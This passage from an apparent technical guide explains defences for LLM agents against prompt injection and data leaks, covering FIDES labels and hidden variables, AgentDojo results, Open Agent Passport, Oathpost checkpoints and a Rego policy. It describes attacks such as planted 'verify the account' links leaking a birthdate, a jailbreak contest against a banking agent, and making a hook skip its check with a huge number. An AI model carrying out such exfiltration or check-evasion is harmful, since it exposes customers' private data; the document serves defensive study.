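The documentation site counts as a recipient because a page request can carry data in its URL. The last row applies to the date itself and to paraphrases such as "turned 38 on Pi Day". It also applies to any reply the model wrote with the birthdate in its context, even if the reply doesn't mention the birthdate.

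### Hidden variables

A model's context is all the text it receives as input. FIDES can't determine which parts of the context influenced a sentence the model writes, so it gives the model's output the combined label of everything in the context. If the support agent read the customer's record, every web address it wrote afterwards would count as customer data. The policy would then block even a harmless request for a manual page.

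FIDES gets around this by keeping restricted data out of the context. When a tool returns a value whose label is more restrictive than the context's, FIDES stores the value in its own memory and shows the model only a name for it. Here is how the support agent might handle a complaint about file exports:

1. The agent opens the customer's message. An outsider wrote it, so FIDES stores it and shows the model the name `#message#`.
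2. The agent asks a second, isolated model which of eight manual topics the message concerns. This model has no tools, so an instruction planted in the message can't make it send anything. The policy lets the main model see the answer, "exports", because a choice among eight topics conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits.
3. The agent looks up the customer's record, and FIDES hides the email address and birthdate as `#email#` and `#birthdate#`.
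4. The agent fetches the manual page on exports. Its context is still public, so the request goes through.
5. The isolated model writes a summary of the fault, which FIDES stores as `#summary#`.
6. The agent calls the ticket tool with `#summary#` and `#email#`. FIDES replaces the names with the stored values, checks the label of each value against the ticket service, and sends the ticket.

If the model had put `#birthdate#` in the ticket, the check would have failed. FIDES would have stopped the injected "verify the account" instruction earlier, by hiding the manual page's untrusted text from the main model.

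The isolated model can still be misled. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email with instructions to leave the summary empty. The user would then get a bad summary, but the attacker couldn't choose the agent's next action.

Sometimes the main model needs to read a hidden value in full to decide what to do. It can have FIDES reveal the value, but the model's context then takes on the value's label, which may rule out later actions.

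Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, in May 2026, according to the company's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Agent Framework's version has confidentiality labels for "public" data, "private" data and data tied to a user's identity, according to Microsoft's documentation.

### What the policies check before data leaves

FIDES runs its checks before each tool call, using the labels on the call and its arguments. The two basic checks determine whether untrusted data could have influenced the decision to make the call, and whether every recipient is allowed to read the data the call would send.

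The second check doesn't stop an attacker from making the agent send a message, but it limits the message to data that its recipients were entitled to anyway. In their tests, Costa and colleagues also made it fail for any message with an untrusted link, because links can leak data over the web. They combined the two checks differently for different tools:

| Tools | A call goes through if |
|---|---|
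| Paying money, changing a password, deleting a file | The decision is trusted |
| Sending an email or chat message | The recipients may read the data, or the decision is trusted |
| Adding people to a calendar event | The recipients may read the data, and the decision is trusted |

The "or" in the second row means that an agent may send private data to someone the label excludes, as long as no untrusted text influenced the decision. The reasoning is that the user probably intended it. That assumption is fair when guarding against attacks, but poor when the agent itself could make a mistake. If the support agent put a birthdate in a ticket by mistake, this rule would let the ticket through, so the company should use the stricter "and" rule for its ticket tool.

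FIDES blocks explicit flows, in which a program copies data, but deliberately leaves open what Denning called implicit flows. After the statement "if *a* = 0 then *b* := 0", for example, an observer who knows that *b* wasn't 0 before can tell from *b* whether *a* was 0, though the program never copied *a*. Similarly, someone who can see an agent's sequence of tool calls may infer something from its choices, much as an attacker could from ChatGPT's choice among permitted addresses. Costa and colleagues accept this because blocking implicit flows would in effect forbid any publicly visible action once the agent has read something confidential.

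### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts while planted instructions try to divert it. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals. Against an ordinary agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded. With hidden variables but no policy checks, 21 succeeded, and with the checks on, none did. (AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against the full system. The researchers excluded them after looking at each case, for reasons such as a policy having blocked the attacker's action.)

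An agent with labels and checks but no hidden variables also stopped every attack. The variables are meant to help the agent complete more tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, with GPT-4o and with o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

| Model and protection | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
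| GPT-4o, labels and checks only | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| o1, none | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| o1, labels and checks only | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| o1, FIDES | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

The hidden variables recovered 8 percentage points of task completion with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, but FIDES still completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. With o1, the loss was about 23 points when the policy checks were on. The 6.3% loss reported in the paper is for FIDES with those checks turned off.

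Much of this loss is deliberate. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, perhaps by scheduling a payment. No rule based on labels can permit that and also stop an attacker who edits the file. Other failures came from the model, which sometimes confused variable names or read untrusted data it didn't need.

In the test, the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company can't label its data that way because it doesn't know which fields an attacker will choose. The researchers also hid values only when the integrity label required it, never because of confidentiality. The results are therefore strong evidence that labels can stop planted instructions, but weaker evidence about how an agent would perform if much of its data were confidential.

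### Telling the model about the labels

The FIDES team's next system, Prudentia, shows the model the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared it with FIDES on AgentDojo. This time a person could approve a call that failed a check, so the researchers counted the tasks completed without approval and the approvals needed across all completed tasks.

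| Model | System | Completed with no approval | Completed with approvals | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | FIDES | 50.1% | 64.3% | 18.8 |
| o3-mini | Prudentia | 59.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Showing GPT-5 the rules raised unaided completion by 15.6 points, while replacing o3-mini with GPT-5 under FIDES raised it by only 7 points. Even a better model will keep breaking the rules by accident if it can't see them.

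Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which means declaring it trusted. If a harmless email lists ten jobs to do, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. However, Prudentia requires more processing. With GPT-4o, it cost 4 to 10 times as much per task as labels and checks alone, though still less than 7 cents.

The approval figures are calculated as if the user allowed every harmless call and stopped every harmful one, but users who approve by habit will allow some harmful ones. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the labels in each approval prompt so that the user can see where the data came from.

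### Why labels spread

Suppose each customer's record may go only to the company and to that customer. The support agent reads Maria's record to answer her question and then reads Tom's. The readers of anything it writes next are

{company, Maria} ∩ {company, Tom} = {company},

so it can't reply to either of them. Nothing has leaked, and the agent may have had no intention of mixing the two cases, but the label allows for the possibility that it did.

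*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls this label explosion. In an ordinary program, an analyst can trace which inputs affect which outputs. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a language model, so the only safe assumption is that its output carries the labels of all its input. After the model has read enough, every piece of data has every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

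The simplest remedy is to start a new session for each customer. Dividing the work among several agents has a similar effect, because each agent collects only the labels of what it has read. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps by simulating teams of 5 to 20 agents, mostly on tasks of 20 tool calls, some of which returned sensitive data. They measured lost usefulness as the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

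Labels spread less when agents could talk to each other directly. With five agents and four sensitive calls, sending messages through a central coordinator raised the share by about 5 percentage points, since the coordinator picked up the labels of everything it passed on. Labels also spread less in larger teams and in teams where a few agents handled all the sensitive tools. But more agents mean more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190.

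No arrangement kept the labels from spreading, because some steps of a task depend on sensitive data even in an ideal layout. Gregory and colleagues used no language model and no hidden variables, so their exact percentages may not carry over to a system like FIDES. The direction of their results is still plausible, and it gives the support company a reason to let one agent read the database and another read the web.

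Another approach estimates which inputs influenced the output. Costa and colleagues mention a method by Siddiqui and others that finds the part of the context that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from that part alone. *GIF* (2026) scores how strongly each labelled token (a word or piece of a word) affected the output, and a language model then uses the scores to allow or deny the action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes soft labels that record how much information an output carries about each source.

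Such estimates should let more harmless requests through, but they weaken the main advantage of labels over content inspection, which is that a label stays on data even when it is paraphrased. If the software underestimates the birthdate's influence on a sentence, the sentence loses its label and the birthdate leaks.

### Declassification

Labels only become more restrictive, so a useful system needs a way to relax them. Declassification is an authorised decision to let labelled data go to a destination its label would otherwise forbid. The support company declassifies data when it decides that a customer's email address may go to a new supplier.

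An attacker could influence a decision to declassify data. Security researchers call declassification "robust" if untrusted data can't affect it, and FIDES's "or" rule for messages is an example. The rule stops an attacker from triggering a release, but as the birthdate example showed, it doesn't check whether the release is sensible.

Releasing only short answers, such as a yes or no, limits the damage from each release. But short answers add up, just as ChatGPT's choices of address could. Fifty-two yes-or-no answers are enough for a random password of ten letters and digits. A policy that treats short answers as harmless should therefore also limit their number. (FIDES's design includes such restricted answers, but the AgentDojo tests did not use them.)

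A person can decide instead. Kolluri and colleagues considered having Prudentia ask the user to declassify a piece of data, just as it asks for endorsement. They chose to have the user approve each call, because whether private data should be released depends on who will receive it and why. This seems right, since a user who agrees to send a birthdate to an identity-checking service has not agreed to put it in a ticket.

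The FlowSeal system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) combines labels with content inspection. It keeps a conservative list of the records that could have influenced a message. If the agent tries to send sensitive data to a recipient the policy has no information about, a checker first compares the message with those records. The checker can make mistakes, but its task is easier than that of the filters in the Silent Egress experiment, because it can look for a paraphrase of one particular birthdate instead of anything that might be private. Labels also supply a list of the records that the agent has read, which exact matching lacked.

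### Missing and wrong labels

FIDES depends on the first label being correct. Microsoft's summary of the method begins with labelling every piece of data the agent takes in, which is a large job for most companies. A database column of birthdates is easy to label, but a folder of old documents or a web page that anyone can edit is harder.

Costa and colleagues inferred an email's readers from its sender and recipients, and they acknowledge that someone may have shared the email more widely. In that case the label is stricter than necessary, which is safe. A label that is too permissive is worse than a missed detection by a filter, because it affects everything derived from the data. If an employee pastes a customer's details into a public manual page, FIDES will treat them as public from then on.

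Data with no label poses the same problem as a request of unknown class. Treating it as secret is safer but would block most of what the agent writes after reading it, so the company's staff would have a reason to assign a permissive label quickly to get the agent working again.

A label can also cover too much. If the company gives each customer record a single label, that label has to be strict enough for the birthdate, so the agent can't put anything from the record in a ticket. Labelling each field avoids this but takes more work.

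Tools that read a lot of data cause a similar problem, because FIDES labels a tool's result according to everything the tool may have read. For a database lookup, that is one record, but for a command line it could be every file in the sandbox. FIDES therefore probably suits an agent with a few narrow tools, like the support agent, better than a coding agent.

### Data flow control

A rule for the class "customer data" treats every customer's records alike. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) proposes rules about individual records. Databases can already track which stored records contributed to each line of a result, and Summers's system uses this history to block results that break a rule before anyone sees them. A rule might allow one person's receipts to appear only in totals across many people, or bar an agent working for one customer from using another's data. The system adds the rule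 to the database query, which slowed queries by approximately 0% on five database programs.

In September 2026, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues extended the method to agents in *Environment Steering*. They store the user's request and the input and output of every tool as database tables. Each pending tool call is a new row, and the system checks where the row's values came from before it makes the call. In one of their examples, a user wants to buy the same shirt again. The rule requires the product number to come from the user's order history, so the agent can't follow an instruction in an advertisement to add diet pills.

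When a call breaks a rule, the system sends the model an explanation of which condition failed and which records it may use. On the AgentDyn benchmark, with the open-weight model Qwen3 235B, this specific explanation raised task completion by 6.5% compared with no defence. Against the same baseline, a generic warning cut completion by 10.5%, and ending the task at the first violation cut it by 36.2%. Attack success was close to zero in all three cases. With specific explanations, the agent completed 61% of tasks and no attacks succeeded.

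The FIDES results aren't directly comparable with those of Summers and colleagues, whose defence made the agent more successful. AgentDyn pairs each task with an attack, so the unprotected agent fails some tasks because the attack distracts it, while the FIDES completion figures come from runs without attacks. FIDES also used the same few policies throughout, whereas Summers and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write rules for each task, starting from examples they had corrected by hand.

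Some of the protection also comes from a language model's judgement. In AgentDyn, the same document can contain both a planted instruction and information the agent needs, so a value's origin doesn't show whether it is safe. For these cases, the researchers have a model check the text for instructions aimed at the agent. Their system also can't trace data once a language model has rewritten it. One sample rule searches the agent's answer for stored Social Security numbers and would miss a number written out in words.

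### When limiting the recipient is enough

In their instructions to the model that writes their rules, Summers and colleagues make an argument that would make much of this unnecessary. If the user's request names the recipient and a rule blocks every other recipient, an attacker can't receive the data, whatever the message contains. They call such a rule "correct and SUFFICIENT" against exfiltration, and tell the model not to write rules about message content, because such rules are fragile and block legitimate messages.

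The argument works for a simple case. If a user asks the agent to send a summary to a manager, a planted instruction can change the summary but not who receives it. The rule needs no labels or detector, and encoding or paraphrase can't get around it.

In general, though, the rule protects private data only if

everyone who can read what arrives at the named recipient ⊆ readers(*x*)

for every piece of data *x* that the agent might include, where ⊆ means that the second group contains the whole of the first. The table tests the rule on five requests. The last two results follow from gaps in the rules that Summers and colleagues describe.

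| Request | Result under the recipient rule | Should it go through? |
|---|---|---|
| An email to an attacker's address | Refused | No |
| A ticket with a birthdate, sent to the ticket service the user named | Allowed | No, the service isn't entitled to it |
| Private code in a comment on a public project the user named | Allowed | No, anyone can read it |
| An email to the named manager, with the attacker in blind copy | Allowed | No |
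| A page request with private data in its address, when the user named no site | Allowed | No |

The ticket and the public comment show a flaw in the argument itself, which depends only on whether the recipient is an attacker. In two examples from the paper's introduction, the data also goes where the user asked. In one, a user asks for a patient's health records and the agent returns a different patient's. In the other, the user asks the agent to publish a file that contains a secret key. The researchers stop both leaks with rules about content.

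The problem with blind copies is a fault in the software. FIDES can't check the lists of people in copy or blind copy, so the researchers tell the model not to use those fields. They could presumably fix this by splitting the lists into single addresses, as they already do for the main recipients.

The page request is harder to fix. Summers and colleagues leave web addresses unrestricted when the user names no site, because an agent has to follow links to do its work. They rely on a separate layer to handle suspicious addresses, so the injected "verification" link would pass the recipient rule. A rule like ChatGPT's, which opens only publicly recorded addresses, would close most of that gap.

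The argument also doesn't apply when the user hasn't named the recipient, as when the agent has to pay a bill using the account number printed on it. The researchers' rule then requires the number to appear in the text the agent read. An attacker who wrote that text can easily meet this condition, so the decision again depends on a model that looks for planted instructions.

The support company could make the argument hold for its tickets by limiting what the agent can read. It would remove birthdates and anything else the ticket service isn't allowed to receive from the agent's version of the customer database, start a new session for each customer, and let only its own staff open the tickets. Everything in the session could then go to the ticket service, and a rule on the host and the API key would be enough for that tool. If the agent also had to send birthdates to an identity-checking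 service, it would need access to them, and the company would need labels to keep them out of the tickets.

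## Open Agent Passport and Oathpost: one policy enforced at several points

Labels on data protect it only if the program that decides on a request receives them. That program is often a policy decision point, a service that allows or denies a proposed action based only on a description of it. A rule about personal data therefore works only if the description includes a reliable record of whether the request contains any.

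The Open Agent Passport, released in March 2026, has a setting for personal data but relies on the caller to report whether a call contains any. A November 2026 study of another system, Oathpost, enforced one policy at four checkpoints and found that three of them could handle only some of the test cases.

### What a passport contains

*Open Agent Passport (OAP) v1.0.0* (2026) defines three objects: a passport with an agent's identity and permissions, a decision on a proposed action, and a proof for later audit. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, gives an example passport for a research agent, with these fields among others:

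| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `capabilities` | `web.fetch`, `data.file.read`, `payments.charge` | The kinds of action the agent may take |
| `allowed_domains` | `api.github.com`, `*.acme.internal` | The hosts it may contact |
| `currency_limits` | $5,000 per payment, $25,000 per day | The most it may spend |
| `allow_pii` | `false` | It may not handle personal data (PII, personally identifiable information) |

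A registry signs the passport, and the software verifies the signature on every tool call, so an agent can't raise its own limits by editing the file. Before a tool runs, a hook in the agent's framework sends the call for a decision:

1. If the passport isn't active, or doesn't list this kind of action, refuse.
2. Find the policy pack, a published set of rules for this kind of action. If there is none, refuse.
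3. If the passport's level of identity verification is too low for the pack, refuse.
4. If any rule in the pack finds a violation, such as a payment above the limit, refuse.
5. Otherwise, allow the call.

These steps don't use a language model, so the same call always gets the same decision, no matter how persuasive the text that led to it was.

### Who reports personal data

The payment limit works because the amount is part of the call. If the agent asks to pay $50, the decision service checks $50 and the payment service pays $50. A label for whether a message contains personal data is different, because the receiving server doesn't act on it. If the label is wrongly set to "no", the decision service may allow a message it would otherwise block, and the personal data is still sent.

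The decision service can't check for itself what data a call contains. Uchibeke states that OAP "evaluates actions, not content" and lists attacks through content among the things it doesn't stop. Uchibeke's company, APort, offers a policy pack for data exports with row limits and controls on personal data, according to its *Open Agent Passport (OAP) Specification*. APort's *Privacy Policy* (2025) states, however, that the company's service receives facts about a call, such as an export's row count, and avoids processing raw personal data. In the same document, APort tells customers never to send confidential fields that a policy doesn't require.

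That is sensible for privacy, but the service then has to accept the caller's answer. If the model supplies that answer as an argument of the call, a planted instruction can tell the model to report that the call contains no personal data. A content filter or a provenance label in the host program would be a better source, though the answer would be only as accurate as the filter or label. OAP refuses calls that lack a required field, so a missing answer is safe if the pack requires one, but a wrong answer could still let a prohibited call through.

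Even correct answers would not be enough for the support agent. The issuer sets `allow_pii` when it creates the passport, as in a sample from APort that also permits exports of up to 10,000 rows. The setting isn't tied to a domain, so together the two fields amount to

allow(*h*, *c*) = yes if *h* is in `allowed_domains`, and either *c* is not personal data or `allow_pii` is true; otherwise no.

The support agent may send a customer's email address to the ticket service but not to the documentation site. With both domains on the list, neither value of `allow_pii` gives that result:

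| `allow_pii` | Email address to the ticket service | Email address to the documentation site |
|---|---|---|
| `false` | Refused | Refused |
| `true` | Allowed | Allowed |
| What the company wants | Allowed | Refused |

The company could split the work between two agents with separate passports, one for reading the web and one for filing tickets. It could also write its own policy pack with a rule for each destination.

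### A bank that allows no transfers

APort runs a public contest in which people try to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 did, and nobody won the $5,000 prize.

This is good evidence that people can persuade the model to make a transfer and that the hook catches the resulting call, but weak evidence about policies that have to permit useful work. The strictest passport had no capabilities and a limit of $0, so it would have blocked an honest customer's transfer too. Uchibeke founded APort, which makes the product and ran the contest.

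Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, tested a reimplementation of passport-style rules against nine attacks based on real incidents, and the rules blocked four. In the other five, the attacker used a tool that the agent's owner also needed, and rules on the call's arguments couldn't distinguish the attacker from the owner. Kodathala's own system blocked all nine because it requires a signature on each user's message and ties every tool call to the latest signed message.

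A signature wouldn't stop the agent from following the injected "verification" link, since the agent would do so while working on a legitimate request. Kodathala acknowledges this limit. Surapani and colleagues argue that a decision about a call should therefore consider both who delegated the authority for it and where the content that prompted it came from.

Kodathala also found that a decision service is easy to bypass by accident. When two agent products kept their built-in shell, file and web tools alongside the gateway, the model used those tools and never called the gateway. Kodathala recommends disabling the overlapping tools and giving the agent no network route except through the gateway.

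### What each checkpoint can report

A company might use several checkpoints to close such gaps and expect its policy to have the same effect at all of them. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested this expectation on Oathpost, a system Shaw built. Oathpost's four checkpoints query the same policy decision point.

| Checkpoint | Position | What it can report |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's code | A wrapper around each tool function | Every argument and the tool's definition, but no network destination |
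| Tool gateway | Between the agent and an MCP server | The tool's name and arguments, and a destination if the operator has set up rules for that tool |
| Network proxy | On the agent's route to the network | The destination, and the top-level fields of a body in JSON, a common format for structured data |
| Coding agent's hook | A program that the coding agent runs before each tool call | The tool's name and input, and a path or web address for the agent's own file and fetch tools |

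Oathpost's rules cover the caller's identity, the tools a role may use, their arguments, the destination, the number of recent calls, and the person the agent acts for. They don't include a data class. A rule can reject an argument that matches a pattern, which is a simple form of content inspection, or have the checkpoint remove a field such as an access key before the call goes out.

### One policy, 1,865 comparisons

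Shaw ran 1,540 test cases through the wrapper in the agent's code and used the results as a baseline. If a checkpoint could relay a case without changing the case's meaning, it had to match the baseline's decision, its result for every rule and its audit record.

| Checkpoint | Same result as the baseline | Different result | Could not carry the case | No decision | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
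| Agent's code | Baseline | Baseline | 0 | 0 | 39.5 ms |
| Tool gateway | 345 | 0 | 1,195 | 0 | 91.8 ms |
| Network proxy | 1,173 | 0 | 367 | 0 | 54.7 ms |
| Coding agent's hook | 347 | 0 | 1,188 | 5 | 43.9 ms |

All 1,865 comparisons matched (345 + 1,173 + 347). Since one service makes every decision, the result mainly shows that the checkpoints describe each call the same way. Shaw used invented requests and a policy written for the test. The generated cases used numeric addresses for every host, so they didn't test how the proxy handles domain names.

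Of the 367 cases that the proxy couldn't carry, 328 concerned the person the agent acts for. An ordinary web request has no field for a chain of delegation or for the expiry time of the caller's credential. Another 28 cases concerned destinations, some with unusually spelled addresses. The proxy accepts only one standard spelling, which also prevents the kind of fault Guan found in Claude Code, where two programs read the same host name differently.

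The proxy handled 831 of the 859 destination cases, while the gateway and the hook handled only three each. Much of the gap arose because Shaw did not set up destination rules for the gateway or present the coding agent's own fetch tool to the hook. The products may therefore do better in use, though nobody has shown this.

Matching decisions can also hide a fault. When Shaw deliberately made the checkpoints drop a call's arguments, the decisions differed from the baseline in only 120 of 217 cases. In the other 97, the loss showed up only when the test compared the decision request the service received with the original call. If a checkpoint dropped the data class, the loss would be just as hard to notice until someone added a rule that depended on it. A company should therefore check the decision requests its checkpoints send as well as the decisions they get back.

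The delays were measured on one laptop and include the time to save an audit record. If a request had to pass both the wrapper and the proxy, the delays would add up to about 94 milliseconds. Uchibeke reports a median of 53 milliseconds for APort's online service, not counting network time.

### A missing destination

In Oathpost, a call can reach the decision service without a destination. A rule that limits destinations then returns "not applicable", and the service allows the call unless another rule fails. This is deliberate, and two of the test cases check for it.

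Suppose the support company allows only `docs.example` and `tickets.example`, and enforces the rule at a tool gateway that has no destination rules for individual tools. The calls reaching the gateway don't include a host, so the list never blocks anything. The audit record shows that the rule did not apply, but operators won't notice unless they read it. Shaw advises operators to check that every rule they rely on can take effect at each checkpoint they use.

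### When no decision is available

If the decision service doesn't answer, perhaps because it has crashed or the network is down, a checkpoint that "fails closed" refuses the call, while one that "fails open" lets it proceed.

OAP fails closed by default. An operator can choose otherwise, for instance during development, and the audit log records the choice. Oathpost fails open by default and raises an alert. This applies even to agents in its "enforce" mode, whose name suggests the opposite. Enforce mode blocks a call when the service answers "deny", but a separate setting controls what happens when there is no answer. (Oathpost also has an "observe" mode for log-only trials, in which every call proceeds.)

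The one defect that Shaw's comparison found shows why the default matters. The coding agent's hook measures the size of a call before requesting a decision. The measuring software rejects whole numbers of 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion) or more, and the hook treats any such error as a sign that the call is too large, so it never queries the decision service. In all five affected cases, the other checkpoints queried the service, which refused the call.

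| Setting | What the hook does with the call | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | Refuses it, giving the wrong reason | No decision record |
| Fail open | Gives no verdict, so the coding agent's own permission rules decide | A counter of missing decisions goes up by one |

An attacker could exploit this by planting an instruction for the agent to add one huge number to a call. Under the default setting, the policy would then not apply to that call. Shaw demonstrated this on the hook alone, with a stand-in for the decision service and no real coding agent. Whether the call would run depends on the coding agent's permissions.

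Failing open suits a control that mainly keeps records, because a fault in the control then doesn't stop anyone's work. If the control is meant to stop leaks, failing open lets an attacker get data out by finding a request that makes the check fail, even if the policy forbids that request.

Oathpost also has two separate programs evaluate each call. If their results differ on which rules the call fails, the service returns an error instead of using either result. This is cautious, but a checkpoint set to fail open would presumably let the call proceed.

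The support company should choose to fail closed, since a ticket can wait in a queue until the service recovers.

### The support agent's policy

Open Policy Agent (OPA), one of the two programs that Oathpost uses to evaluate rules, reads policies in a language called Rego. The documentation page *Security policies (OPA/Rego)* gives a short Rego policy for an agent's web requests, which refuses everything except GET requests to two hosts. The support agent's policy can take the same form, with rules for the path, the query string and the data classes as well:

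```rego
package support_agent

default allow := false

rules := [
  {"host": "docs.example",
   "path": "^/manual/[a-z0-9-]+$",
   "methods": {"GET"},
   "queries": {""},
   "classes": {"public"}},

  {"host": "tickets.example",
   "path": "^/v2/tickets$",
   "methods": {"POST"},
   "queries": {"", "notify=billing"},
   "classes": {"public", "internal", "contact"}},

  {"host": "tickets.example",
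   "path": "^/v2/tickets/[0-9]+$",
   "methods": {"GET"},
   "queries": {""},
   "classes": {"public", "internal", "contact"}}
]

allow if {
  some rule in rules
  input.port == 443
  input.host == rule.host
  regex.match(rule.path, input.path)
  input.method in rule.methods
  input.query in rule.queries
  count(input.classes) > 0
  every class in input.classes { class in rule.classes }
}
```

The three rules let the agent read a manual page, create a ticket and read an existing ticket. The last block allows a request only if a single rule matches every part of it. Because nothing else can allow a request, the order of the rules doesn't matter.

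The policy splits customer data into two classes. The `contact` class covers a customer's name and email address, which the ticket service may receive, and `private` covers everything else in the record, including birthdates. No rule lists `private` or `secret`, so the agent can't send data of either class anywhere.

A request can carry several classes, and the chosen rule must permit all of them. An empty list would pass that test because it has no class that the rule could reject. The line with `count` therefore requires at least one class, so harmless requests must carry the class `public`.

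The path patterns are narrow on purpose. The pattern for reading a ticket matches `/v2/tickets/4812` but not `/v2/tickets/4812/attachments`, which Coder's wildcard would allow. The only query string the agent may add is `notify=billing`, so an injected instruction can't use the query string to have a ticket copied to an attacker's address.

### Four requests

| Request | Method and address | Classes | Decision |
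|---|---|---|---|
| A manual lookup | GET `docs.example/manual/exports` | `public` | Allow |
| A ticket with the customer's name and email | POST `tickets.example/v2/tickets` | `internal`, `contact` | Allow |
| The same name and email, sent to the documentation site | GET `docs.example/manual/maria-silva-mail-example` | `contact` | Deny |
| A ticket with a password-protected archive | POST `tickets.example/v2/tickets` | `internal`, `unknown` | Deny |

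The manual lookup matches the first rule in every part. The ticket combines staff notes with contact details, and the second rule permits both classes. If the agent added the customer's birthdate, the list would also contain `private` and the policy would refuse the ticket.

The leak to the documentation site has a permitted host, path and method, because the customer's details look like the name of a manual page. A domain list, a method limit and Coder's path rules would all have allowed it, since only the data class `contact` distinguishes it from an ordinary page request.

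The archive fails because no rule lists `unknown`. The company could have the agent ask the customer for an unprotected copy, or pass the file to an employee.

### Which checkpoint supplies each field

No single checkpoint in Shaw's study could supply all of this policy's input. The proxy can read the address and method but can't detect that `maria-silva-mail-example` came from a customer's record. A wrapper in the agent's code can get that fact from a provenance label, but it may not have the final address, because a server can redirect the request after the tool has started.

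The company therefore has to pass the classes from the wrapper to the proxy. For the ticket in the second row, this could work as follows:

1. The model calls the ticket tool. The wrapper reads the labels on the summary and the email address, and lists the classes `internal` and `contact`.
2. The wrapper adds a signed header with this list and a fingerprint of the request's method, address and body.
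3. The proxy decrypts the request, verifies the signature and checks that the fingerprint still matches. It then removes the header.
4. The proxy sends the host, port, path, method, query string and classes to the decision service.
5. If the answer is "allow", the proxy discards any login details that came with the request, adds the company's API key and forwards the ticket.

The fingerprint prevents a program from attaching the classes of a harmless request to a different one. The signing key has to stay out of the model's reach, which is easier for this agent than for a coding agent because it has no command line. The proxy can also scan the text itself and add any class it finds:

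classes(request) = classes from labels ∪ classes found by inspection.

Inspection can then make the decision stricter but never looser. If the scan fails or can't open a file, the proxy adds `unknown`.

| Field | Supplied by | How it could be missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host and port | Network proxy | A program tries to avoid the proxy | The request fails, because the sandbox has no other route out |
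| Path, query string and method | Network proxy, with TLS interception | Interception is off | Deny |
| Data classes | Wrapper in the agent's code | A program sends a request without the wrapper, or the fingerprint doesn't match | Deny |
| The decision | Policy decision point | The service is down or too slow | The proxy refuses the request |

The policy denies a request with a missing field because, in Rego, comparing that field with a value doesn't succeed, so the `allow` block fails and the default of denial applies. A policy made of prohibitions would allow the request, since a rule such as "refuse if the class is `secret`" never matches a request that has no class.

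A redirect points to a new address, which the old fingerprint doesn't match, so the proxy refuses the new request until the wrapper signs it. This is inconvenient if the documentation site moves its pages, but it stops the site from sending the agent elsewhere with a header meant for the first address.

The tool gateway and the coding agent's hook aren't needed here. If the company later moved the ticket tool behind a gateway, the gateway would report the tool's name and arguments but no host, so this policy would refuse every ticket. The operator would have to give the gateway a fixed destination for the tool. Under Oathpost's handling of missing destinations, the tickets would go through, and nobody would have reason to notice the missing host.

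After a log-only trial with invented customers, the company can test the finished system by resending the two permitted requests, leaving out one field each time. All of these requests should fail. The company should then stop the decision service and check that the complete requests also fail.
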